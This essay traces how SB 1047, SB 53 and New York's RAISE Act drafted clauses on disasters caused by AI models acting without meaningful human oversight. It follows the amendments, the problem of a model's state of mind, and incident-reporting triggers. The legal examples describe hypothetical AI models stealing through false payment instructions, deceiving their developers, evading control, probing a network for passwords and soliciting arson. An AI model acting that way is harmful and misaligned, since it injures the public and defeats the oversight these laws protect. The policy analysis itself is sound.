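# How California and New York Drafted Their Clauses on Harm Caused by AI Acting Without Human Oversight: SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

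## What are these clauses, and how does a bill's wording change before it becomes law?

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state measures on frontier models, the very large general-purpose AI models that a few companies train at great expense. All three aim to prevent disasters, meaning mass casualties or at least half a billion dollars in damage, and each defines the disasters it covers. Each definition names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each also includes a clause about a model that, with hardly any human direction, does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. This is the autonomous-conduct clause. The human-involvement phrase is the wording in that clause that sets how little human involvement there must be, such as "limited human intervention".

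State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as versions of those models given more than $10 million of further training. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* lists developers' main duties: to write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted version, to have an outside audit every year, and to have a "kill switch" for every copy they controlled. The bill also barred developers from using a model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for the disasters it covered. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin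 Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and the new bill drew on its report. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts the heavier duties on those with revenues above $500 million a year. It is a transparency law that requires developers to publish and report information but does not forbid them to release a model.

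In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version both houses passed in June 2025, covered developers who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It required them to keep a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours, and hold back any model whose release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on terms that replaced most of this with California's text but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline.

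### The definition, taken apart

SB 53's term for the disaster is "catastrophic risk". Because the term refers to a risk, a developer can owe duties even if no harm has happened. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and come from the developer's own development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.

The harm must also be large enough: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The developer's activity need not be the sole cause, but it must "materially contribute" to the harm. All the harm must arise from a single incident, so losses from unrelated thefts, for example, can't be added together to reach the threshold.

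During that incident the model must be doing at least one of three things:

- (A) giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) acting, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- (C) evading the control of its developer or user.

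Item (B) is the autonomous-conduct clause. The human-involvement phrase comes before both halves of the clause, so it applies to the cyberattack as well as the four crimes. The act defines neither "meaningful" nor "cyberattack". Items (A) and (C) do not contain the phrase, so an event that falls outside (B) because somebody was supervising can still qualify under (A) or (C).

Three kinds of risk are excluded: those from information publicly available in much the same form outside a foundation model (the broader class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models), those from lawful activity of the federal government, and those from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate section excludes losses in the value of equity. Suppose that an AI agent, running with nobody watching, takes $1.2 billion from a bank by sending false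 payment instructions. This counts because it is theft by false pretense, occurs in one incident, and exceeds the threshold. If the agent takes $300 million and the bank's shares then lose $2 billion, only the $300 million counts.

### What depends on it

Most of SB 53's requirements depend on these few lines. Every large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which SB 53 defines as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose such a risk, the mitigations it applies, and its use of third parties to check both. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of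 any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Frontier developers of every size are barred from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", only some of which depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. Those that do include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model's deception of its developer if it subverts controls and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Loss of control or theft of a model's weights must be reported if it causes death or bodily injury, whether or not it falls under that definition. The developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

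The whistleblower protection is in the Labor Code, which has its own copy of the definition. That copy says "foundation model" where the main text says "frontier model", so an employee can also warn about a smaller model that the same company built. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

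Under SB 53, a large developer that breaches its publishing and reporting duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. The definition of harm mattered more in SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, because it also determined which models a developer could not release. A narrow clause in those texts would have let a developer release a model that a broader clause would have blocked, whereas in SB 53 it only reduces the subjects a developer must cover in what it publishes and reports.

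### How the words change in California

A California bill exists as a series of dated versions. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists twelve for SB 1047: the introduced text, ten amended texts, and the final text that went to the governor. Each amended version reprints the whole bill, with deleted words struck through and new ones in italics. Copies without this formatting can mislead readers because deleted words look like part of the current text. For example, one plain-text copy of the 16 April 2024 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), contains the phrase "require authorize" where "authorize" replaced "require".

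A bill can be amended in several ways, and SB 53 was amended in most of them. LegiScan's *CA SB53* marks the changes of 27 February and 8 July 2025 as "author's amendments", which the member carrying the bill submits and a committee accepts without a vote on the merits. A committee can also require changes as a condition of its approval, which the bill's history records as "do pass as amended". Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported one such case on 16 July, when an Assembly committee added third-party audits before it voted 9–0 for the bill. The full Assembly can also amend a bill, as it did on 5 September. Because the Senate had passed an earlier text, it then had to agree to the Assembly's changes, which it did on 13 September by 29 votes to 8.

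After that, nobody can change the wording. The governor can sign or veto the bill but not rewrite it, so a governor who wants different language has to get it in beforehand. That seems to have happened with SB 53. Encode, one of the organisations behind the bill, told CalMatters that Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*).

### How they change in New York

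New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time the bill is amended and reprinted. The Assembly bill for the RAISE Act was A6453, then A6453-A, then A6453-B, and its Senate companion, S6953, went through the same letters. The heading of the B version lists the steps: the committee releases the bill, the house amends and reprints it, and the bill returns to the committee.

New York bills also mark changes differently. Underscoring marks text that is new compared with existing law, and brackets mark existing law that the bill would remove. Because the RAISE Act added a wholly new article to the General Business Law, the entire article is marked as new in every print. A reader therefore has to compare the Senate's A and B prints to see that "limited human intervention" became "no meaningful human intervention".

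New York's governor also has a tool that California's lacks, the chapter amendment. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes it as an agreement that the governor will sign a bill instead of vetoing it only if lawmakers immediately revise it as the governor asks. The governor signs the text that the legislature passed, and a second bill then changes it. For the RAISE Act, Hochul and Bores settled on a compromise, and lawmakers introduced the second bill, A9449, just before the 2026 session opened, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

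In December 2025 New York agreed to align its law with California's, but it didn't enact the changes until March 2026. Until then, the signed RAISE Act kept its June wording. That wording was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after signing, which by a simple count of days was 19 March 2026. Eight days after that date, Hochul signed the second bill, which moved the effective date to 1 January 2027.

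### Timeline, February 2024 to March 2026

The dates for New York's final steps come from PRIA's *New York S 8828*, which tracks the Senate counterpart of A9449. The spring 2024 wording of SB 1047 comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, and the August 2024 wording comes from ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

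| Date | Step | Human-involvement phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 and spring | Wiener introduces SB 1047; Senate committees consider it | "autonomously" |
| 22–28 August 2024 | Assembly amends SB 1047 for the last time, then passes it | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | the same |
| 7 January to early September 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53; six rounds of amendments follow | moves from "limited" to "no meaningful" during the year |
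| Spring 2025 | RAISE Act, A print | "limited human intervention" |
| 12 June 2025 | New York legislature passes the RAISE Act, B print | "no meaningful human intervention" |
| 5 September 2025 | Assembly amends SB 53 for the seventh and last time | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | the same as on 5 September |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act and agrees changes with the legislature | still "no meaningful human intervention" |
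| 6 January 2026 | Bores introduces A9449 | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the Senate counterpart, S8828, as Chapter 96 | the same as in A9449 |

### Which records show who wanted a change

Dated versions of a bill prove what changed and when, but not why. Even a close match between two texts proves only copying. For example, the findings at the head of A9449 (New York State Assembly, 2026) follow California's almost word for word, and even list wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI. This shows that the text came from California, but not who asked for it.

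The procedural labels in bill histories show at what stage an amendment entered a bill, but they are weak evidence of who drafted it. FastDemocracy lists a committee as passing SB 1047 "as amended" on 15 August 2024, which reads as if the committee wrote the changes. However, the Los Angeles Times (2024) attributed that day's changes to Wiener, and a summary from the bill's own side is titled *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

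The best evidence of who prompted a change is a letter or testimony that asked for particular wording before it appeared in the bill. This shows only that someone requested the wording, and other people may have made the same request. The request must also concern the clause in question. According to Brookings, Anthropic asked for a limit on when the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047, but that isn't evidence that the company prompted any other amendment made that month.

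Legislative staff write committee analyses, which are useful for finding out which organisations support or oppose a bill. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SB 53's sponsors (in California, the outside groups that promote a bill) as Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. It listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and the California Chamber of Commerce as opposed unless amended. However, an organisation's position usually concerns the whole bill rather than one phrase in it.

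Participants in the fight over a bill know more about it than outsiders do, but they also have more at stake. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, a New York State Senate statement from the sponsors' side, says that tech lobbyists and venture capitalists "spent millions" trying to kill or weaken the RAISE Act. This is good evidence that the bill was contested, but it comes from one side. Hochul's approval message is official but general. Berman and Oberfield quote her objection to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which could apply to dozens of provisions.

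Law-firm notes are useful for dates, but they can get a bill's wording wrong, as can policy groups' summaries. In July 2025, weeks after the RAISE Act had passed, Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) still gave the phrase as "limited human intervention" and counted harm from a developer's "creation" of a model. Both wordings are in the A print but not the B print, so the firm had evidently worked from the superseded text. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* has the wording that passed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* gives the casualty threshold as "50 or more" people, but both statutes set it at more than 50. It also lists the threshold alongside the kinds of model conduct, as though either alone were enough.

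## How did SB 1047 first describe crimes committed by an AI model?

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), on 7 February 2024. That version listed four kinds of disaster. One was at least $500 million of damage by an AI model that "autonomously engages" in conduct that would break the Penal Code if a person did it. In that clause, only the word "autonomously" addressed human involvement, and the bill did not define it.

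The other three items were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and other comparably severe threats to public safety and security.

The clause covered any violation of the Penal Code, even a misdemeanour, if the damage was large enough, but it did not count deaths as harm in themselves. If a model had killed 200 people without destroying much property, the clause would have applied only if a court had assigned the deaths a monetary value and counted it as "damage", which the bill also left undefined. Otherwise, the case would have depended on the catch-all item for comparable threats.

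The clause also had no rule for adding up losses. The cyberattack item allowed for "a single incident or multiple related incidents", but the autonomous-conduct clause did not mention incidents. A developer could not tell from the text whether thousands of small thefts by copies of one model would count together toward the $500 million threshold.

The clause did not cover crimes outside California's Penal Code. Many of the state's offences are in other codes. The specific offence of manipulating share prices, for example, is in the Corporations Code. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, left out this limit when it paraphrased the clause as conduct that would be "criminal if done by a human".

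### What the definition was for

The February version of the bill used the four harms to define a "hazardous capability". A covered model (the bill's name for a frontier model) had such a capability if someone could use the model to enable any of the harms, and if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to a covered model. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out.

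Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. If so, the developer was exempt from most of the bill's duties. Otherwise, it had to include a way to shut the model down, write a safety protocol and meet several other requirements. In the California Legislature's version of 16 April, this decision was now optional and was called the "limited duty exemption", but the question was the same. For the autonomous-conduct clause, this meant predicting whether a model that did not yet exist would be able to commit, by itself, a crime causing $500 million in damage.

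The definition fitted this clause badly. A capability "to be used to enable" harm suggests a person with a tool, but the clause is about a model acting with nobody directing it. The bill's two main prohibitions differed on who or what might cause the harm. A developer could not begin training if there was an unreasonable risk that an individual, "or the covered model itself", might use the hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, but the ban on releasing a model mentioned only an individual. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the 20 March version contains the same difference.

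Read literally, then, the release ban did not apply to a model likely to commit enormous crimes unprompted, unless a person was also likely to use it for harm. A court might have avoided this result by treating anyone who switched the model on as its user, but the ban did not clearly cover the case that the autonomous-conduct clause described.

### Why the model's state of mind matters

California's Penal Code requires every crime to combine an act with a mental state, either intent or criminal negligence. Many crimes require a more specific mental state. Theft requires intent to deprive the owner of the property, and murder requires malice. This mental-state requirement is hard to apply to an AI model because people disagree about whether a model can intend anything, and a court would have no settled way to find out.

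Applying the February text meant imagining a human in the model's place, but the text did not specify the human's state of mind. Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's payments sends $600 million to the wrong accounts. A clerk who did the same would be a thief if he meant to enrich a friend, but not if he made a mistake. Because the conduct is identical in both cases, the clause does not settle whether the agent's act counts as theft.

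A developer could have argued that conduct alone almost never violates the Penal Code. On that reading, the clause would have covered almost nothing. The Attorney General could have replied that the comparison with a human includes whatever state of mind the crime requires. A court might also have looked for evidence of something like intent in the model, such as logs in which it planned the transfers and then hid them. The clause would have covered a very different range of cases under each reading.

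### The 5 June answer

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, after a floor session on 21 May that CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists at four minutes. The California Legislature's version of 5 June, the first from the Assembly, then addressed the problem by describing conduct that would violate the Penal Code if the human had "the necessary mental state".

In a plain-text copy, the clause reads "by a human. human with the necessary mental state". The first "human" ends the old sentence, and the second begins the new wording. California's prints mark changes only from the immediately preceding version, so the repetition also shows when the wording changed. The 16 May version still had the February wording, and the 5 June version added the words about mental state.

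Under the new wording, whoever applied the clause would imagine a human who did what the model did with whatever intention the crime required, so nobody would have to establish what, if anything, the model intended. In the payments example, the imagined clerk means to steal, so the transfers count as theft.

This solution made the clause cover accidents too. If a model running a chemical plant misread a sensor, opened the wrong valve and caused an explosion, its mistake would qualify as criminal conduct, because a human who opened the same valve to kill people would be a murderer. Assuming the intention turns many harmful acts into crimes, so only the word "autonomously", the size of the harm and the kind of crime limit the clause.

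The 5 June version narrowed the kind of crime. The conduct now had to cause either "bodily harm to another human" or theft of, or harm to, property. This would have excluded crimes that do their damage indirectly, such as a model bribing officials, which might do $500 million of damage without injuring anyone or taking anything. The phrase "another human" is a small sign of how awkward the comparison was, because it makes sense only if the offender is also human. The $500 million threshold still applied in every case, so bodily harm counted only if it came with that much damage.

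### The Assembly committee's proposal

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 18 June. Its staff analysis, prepared by Slater Sharp and Josh Tosney, proposed amendments to much of the bill and reprinted most of the text to show them. Deleted and inserted words run together in this document too, as in "violateconstitute a serious or violent felony" and "necessaryrequisite mental state".

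Removing the words that were already in the 5 June version leaves the committee's clause. It covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model autonomously doing something that would be a "serious or violent felony" if a human did it with the "requisite mental state". The summary at the front of the analysis, which gives the clause without deleted words, omits the two items on bodily harm and property. This confirms that the committee meant to delete them.

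| | 7 February to 16 May | 5 June | Committee proposal, 18 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | "autonomously" | "autonomously" | "autonomously" |
| Size of harm | at least $500 million of damage | at least $500 million of damage | mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage |
| Kind of crime | any violation of the Penal Code | any violation that causes bodily harm, theft or harm to property | a "serious or violent felony" |
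| State of mind | not mentioned | the human has the "necessary mental state" | the human has the "requisite mental state" |

The analysis shows what the committee proposed. The amended bill, which the California Legislature published two days later, on 20 June, shows which proposals were adopted. Some of the proposals remain in the California Legislature's final text, which counts mass casualties in this clause and refers to "other grave harms" in its catch-all item. The felony wording is not in the final text.

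Replacing "necessary" with "requisite" did not change the meaning. The addition of mass casualties was a major change, because deaths now counted under this clause without anyone having to assign them a monetary value. The bill did not define how many casualties were "mass".

The felony wording may have narrowed the clause more than the committee intended. The Penal Code lists "serious" and "violent" felonies, mainly for use in sentencing repeat offenders. The lists include murder, robbery and arson, but not ordinary theft or fraud, however large the sum. The proposal did not cite the lists by section number, but a court would probably have used them to interpret the wording. On that reading, the 5 June clause would have covered an agent that stole $600 million by sending false payment instructions, but the committee's clause would not. The theft might still have counted as a cyberattack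 on critical infrastructure or fallen under the catch-all item. The analysis does not discuss the felony wording, so it gives no sign that the committee meant to exclude large thefts.

### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

Until June the bill used two terms for its dangers, "hazardous capability" and "critical harm". A critical harm was any harm listed in the definition of "hazardous capability". The committee's staff proposed keeping only "critical harm" and defining it as any of the listed harms "caused or enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative". A derivative was, roughly, a copy or modified version of the model.

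The staff presented this as a simplification, but the word "caused" also mattered for the autonomous-conduct clause. If a model commits a theft by itself, it is much more natural to say that the model caused the loss than that somebody used it to enable the loss.

The release ban changed in the same way. The proposal prohibited a developer from using or releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it could "cause or enable a critical harm", with no mention of an individual. The staff gave a different reason for this change, which was that the old text required developers to "refrain" from release and so arguably required them only to try. The new wording addressed that concern and also covered models that act alone.

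Another duty changed in a similar way. Developers had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a model's actions and any resulting harm to the model "and any user responsible". The committee's version mentioned only the models.

The committee also proposed to abolish the limited duty exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which opposed the bill, had complained that developers could learn what a model can do only by training it, yet had to decide on the exemption before training began. The staff agreed that this was confusing. They added that it made little sense to exempt some very large models from a bill that treated all such models as risky.

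The committee's version changed what a developer had to show under the autonomous-conduct clause. The exemption had depended on whether the model had, or nearly had, the ability to commit such crimes. Now every developer of a covered model had to assess the risk that the crimes would happen. A model able to empty bank accounts might still pose no unreasonable risk if the developer's safeguards were good enough.

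### The robot on a stabbing spree

The old definition's "significantly more difficult" test also disappeared. The staff argued that the test was too broad. For example, they said, an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree might fall outside the bill, because the model's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant the test for information. If a model repeats a chemistry textbook, it adds little, because a person who misuses the answer could have found it in a library. That reasoning works when the model only advises a person who does the harm, but it works much less well when the model does the harm itself, because people can already commit most of the crimes a model might commit. Applied strictly, the test could have excluded much of what the autonomous-conduct clause was meant to cover.

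One could reply to the staff's example that the clause covered damage done *by an AI model*, which nobody can cause with a knife. On this reading, the bill would still cover the robot unless a smaller model that the bill did not regulate could have controlled it just as well. The staff wrote only that the robot "might not be covered", which suggests that they saw an ambiguity worth removing and were unsure how a court would resolve it.

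The 5 June text also required $500 million of damage, which the robot's stabbing spree would be very unlikely to cause. Covering the example therefore required both a new test and the mass-casualty wording. Even with both, a spree with a handful of victims would probably not have qualified.

The 5 June version had also made the test circular. The test compared the harm with what would be possible without a model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". A model qualified for that exemption if its developer could give reasonable assurance that it had no hazardous capability. A developer therefore could not decide whether a capability was hazardous without knowing which models were exempt, which itself depended on which capabilities were hazardous.

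The committee proposed replacing the test with an exclusion for harms that result from information a model gives out, if the public can get the same information elsewhere. The exclusion does not cover a robot's attack, because an attack is not information. The staff called this solution "imperfect". They thought it would in effect give advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. It also did not account for the possibility that information on the internet had come from another advanced model.

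Wiener agreed to keep working on the language. The final text addresses the second objection by requiring that an ordinary person be able to get the information "from sources other than a covered model".

### The safety-incident trigger

SB 1047 also used the word "autonomously" in its definition of a safety incident, an event that a developer had to report to the state. In these versions, the report went to the Frontier Model Division, a new office the bill would have created. The definition of a safety incident changed several times.

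- On 7 February it covered a model autonomously engaging in "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user had requested.
- By 16 April the behaviour also had to be such that it "materially increases the risk of a hazardous capability being used".
- By 5 June the words "sustained sequence of unsafe" had gone. The 5 June print does not mark them as deleted, so they must have left the bill by 16 May.
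- On 18 June the committee proposed to cover any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. One was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The others were theft or escape of the model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use of the model to cause or enable a critical harm.

Without the words "sustained" and "unsafe", even a single harmless act could be an incident if it raised the risk of something worse. Changing "materially" to "demonstrably" meant that even a small increase in risk could qualify if someone could prove it.

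The harm clause described the disaster that the developer had to prevent, while the reporting trigger required no crime, damage or comparison with a human. Suppose a developer asks a model to summarise some documents during a test, and the model starts searching the company's network for passwords. No critical harm has occurred, but if the developer can see that this makes such harm more likely, it has 72 hours to report the behaviour.

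"Autonomously" probably had different meanings in the two places. In the trigger, the phrase "other than at the request of a user" follows it. That phrase would be redundant if "autonomously" already meant "without being asked", and courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect. This suggests that "autonomously" on its own meant acting without step-by-step direction, whether or not someone had asked for the act.

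The difference matters if, for example, a user tells an agent to defraud pensioners and then leaves it alone for a month. The harm clause could cover the agent's conduct, since nobody is directing it. The trigger's wording about autonomous behaviour would not cover it, because a user requested the fraud, although the developer might still have to report it as unauthorised use. The final text kept this part of the trigger but replaced "autonomously" in the harm clause with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

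### Who argued about this wording

The committee's staff analysis shows that the committee proposed the felony wording and the mass-casualty alternative, but not who first asked for either. The phrase "necessary mental state" was already in the bill when the committee took it up, and the analysis does not show who asked for it or why.

Wiener and the bill's sponsors said little about the clause in the statements that the analysis quotes. Wiener wrote of "appropriate guardrails" for the largest systems and of the bill's plan for a public computing cluster. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote in general terms about serious risks from the most powerful systems. Encode Justice concentrated on which models the bill covered and what they would cost to train. The analysis does not quote the third sponsor, Economic Security California Action. On the definition of harm, the staff attribute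 only one view to Wiener and the sponsors, their explanation of the "significantly more difficult" test.

The staff were clearly thinking about models that act alone. Their analysis opens with a public letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warn of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". The analysis presents the amended bill as a strong framework for overseeing that danger.

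CalChamber also touched on the mental-state problem when it objected to the shutdown requirement. It argued that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm", not with a developer who could not foresee or block every use of its model. This is reasonable when such a user exists, but the autonomous-conduct clause was also meant for cases in which no human intended the harm. CalChamber's principle does not identify who should be liable in those cases, and the passages that the staff quote do not address them.

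A campaign page in favour of the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described the clause as covering "autonomously executed criminal activity". It said that existing models could not do this but that models trained in the next couple of years might. According to Brookings, the main provisions to be misrepresented were those on the required level of confidence in a model's safety, the meaning of perjury, the "kill switch" and the range of developers covered. Its list does not include the autonomous-conduct clause. This is only weak evidence that the clause was uncontroversial, since a provision that critics described accurately would not have been on the list.

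## How did “limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision” enter SB 1047?

"Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" replaced "autonomously" sometime between 18 June and 22 August 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), still used "autonomously" on 18 June. The version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), uses the new phrase, and FastDemocracy lists no amendment after 22 August.

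LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists four amended versions from that period, dated 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The 20 June version is the least likely to have introduced the change, because it followed a committee proposal that kept "autonomously". Any of the other three could have introduced it, and comparing the marked-up prints would show which one did.

There is a case for each of the three versions. The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the bill for 42 minutes, according to CalMatters, and the Legislature published the 3 July version the next day. A judiciary committee is a natural place to rewrite a clause about crimes and states of mind. Wiener had also promised the privacy committee in June to keep working on the bill's terminology. The 19 August version followed the Appropriations Committee's 11–3 vote on 15 August and made the largest known changes of the summer. The 22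 August version came from the Assembly floor, six days before the final vote there.

Letters written at the time can date some of the other changes. On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, wrote to Wiener and quoted the bill's text at the time on models that risked "causing or enabling a critical harm". The same passage in the final text says "causing or materially enabling", so "materially" must have been added later that month. The letter doesn't help date the human-involvement phrase, because it doesn't quote the autonomous-conduct clause.

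The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists about twenty changes, some as minor as dropping a rule on uniform prices, but not the addition of “limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision”. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote the overview. The omission is slight evidence that the phrase was added on 3 July or 22 August. However, Calvin called the document an overview and referred readers to the bill for the rest, so he may have left the phrase out for brevity.

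### The clause that went to the governor

The final clause covers mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, a figure that the bill would have adjusted for inflation every year from 2026. The harm must result from an AI model's conduct, and that conduct must meet two conditions:

- The model acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- The conduct results in death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss. If a human committed it, it would also be a Penal Code crime "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", or the solicitation or aiding and abetting of one.

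The new phrase describes what people around the model were doing, which is easier to prove than whether the model acted "autonomously". A court could look at who had to approve the model's actions, who was on duty and whether anyone read the logs.

The new phrase probably also covers more. Suppose a user tells an agent to raise money for a company and checks on it every two weeks, and the agent raises the money by fraud. The developer could argue that the agent was not autonomous, since a person had set its goal and reviewed its work, but would find it harder to argue that a check every two weeks is more than limited oversight.

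The bill did not define "limited", though, and the "or" between the three nouns is ambiguous. It could mean that limited involvement of any one kind is enough, or that all three kinds must be limited. If an employee watches an agent's trades all day but never stops one, the agent's conduct meets the condition on the first reading, because the employee never intervenes, but not on the second, because the oversight is constant. The difference is important because many companies monitor their systems this way.

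The clause also does not specify whose oversight counts. A developer might be unable to see what its model is doing on a customer's computers while the customer directs every step. The natural reading is that any human's involvement counts, so a model closely directed by a criminal would fall outside the clause. The developer might still have to guard against that criminal under another item in the definition.

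The clause is slightly ungrammatical because it refers to "conduct" that "acts" with limited oversight. This may be a slip, but it ties the test to the particular conduct that caused the harm. An agent that a bank had supervised closely for eleven months could still meet the condition if nobody was supervising it when it emptied the accounts.

The word "autonomously" stayed in the bill's definition of a safety incident. Courts tend to assume that a legislature means different things by different words in the same section, which makes it harder to argue that "limited human oversight" meant the same thing as "autonomously".

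### What else changed in the clause

The final text departs from the committee's June proposal in more than the human-involvement phrase:

| | Committee proposal, 18 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | "autonomously" | "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Kind of crime | a "serious or violent felony" | any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
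| State of mind | imagined human has the "requisite mental state" | named as a feature of the crime |
| Result of the conduct | no separate requirement | death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss |
| Helping others commit crimes | not mentioned | soliciting, or aiding and abetting, counts |

The final text restored a version of the 5 June wording's requirement of bodily harm or harm to property, which the committee had proposed to delete. This requirement limits the kind of conduct the clause covers. A single death satisfies it, but the clause applies only if mass casualties or $500 million of damage result.

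Removing the felony wording also removed the risk that the clause would leave out large thefts. The clause would again cover an agent that stole $600 million by sending false payment instructions, since theft requires intent and results in property loss.

The words on solicitation and aiding and abetting add cases in which a person carries out the crime. Suppose a model, without being asked, hires a man over the internet to set fire to a chemical warehouse, and hundreds of people die. The arsonist is human, but he isn't overseeing the model, so the model's conduct, which is the solicitation, still had limited human involvement.

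The cyberattack item was also reworded. It covers a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" attacks on critical infrastructure, with no condition about human involvement. A developer therefore had to consider an attack on the power grid whether or not a person was directing the model. For theft, fraud and most violence, however, whether the autonomous-conduct clause applied depended on how much humans were involved.

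### Whose state of mind?

The June drafts treated what a model did as if a human had done it with whatever intent the crime required, so even accidents could count as crimes.

The final text no longer assumes that the imagined human had a guilty mind. The crime need only be one "that requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence". This clearly excludes offences that need no guilty mind or only ordinary carelessness. California law, for example, distinguishes vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence from vehicular manslaughter without it. If a model driving a fleet of lorries killed many people through ordinary carelessness, its conduct would match only the second offence, which the clause leaves out. Under the June wording, the same crashes would have counted as murder.

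For the remaining crimes, the text does not specify whether the model itself must have something like the required state of mind. The Attorney General could argue that it need not, because the words only sort crimes into two groups, and once a crime is in the right group, the model's outward conduct is enough. The developer would reply that conduct without the required state of mind is not a crime when a human does it, so it can't be conduct that "would, if committed by a human, constitute a crime". The developer has the stronger argument on the wording, since the drafters removed the words that required a reader to assume the mental state.

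If the developer is right, a court applying the final clause would again need evidence of what the model intended, which the June drafts had made unnecessary.

Gross negligence makes this less of an obstacle than it seems, because a court can compare the conduct with a standard without deciding whether the model has intentions. Grossly negligent conduct is, roughly, far less careful than that of an ordinarily careful person. If the model that runs a chemical plant misread one sensor and caused an explosion, the clause would not apply, because a human operator who made the same mistake would probably not be grossly negligent. If the model had ignored six alarms in a row, a human who did the same would probably be grossly negligent, so the clause would apply.

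The result separates accidents from crimes more sensibly than the June wording did, at least where people die. It works less well for money, because theft requires intent and there is no general crime of losing other people's property through gross carelessness. If an agent sent $600 million to the wrong accounts by mistake, the clause would not cover it on the developer's reading, however careless the agent had been, but it would count as theft on the Attorney General's reading.

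### The developer's part in the harm

The clause is part of a definition that requires a link between the harm and a covered model. The June text required the harm to be "caused or enabled" by such a model or a derivative of it. The August amendments changed this to "caused or materially enabled".

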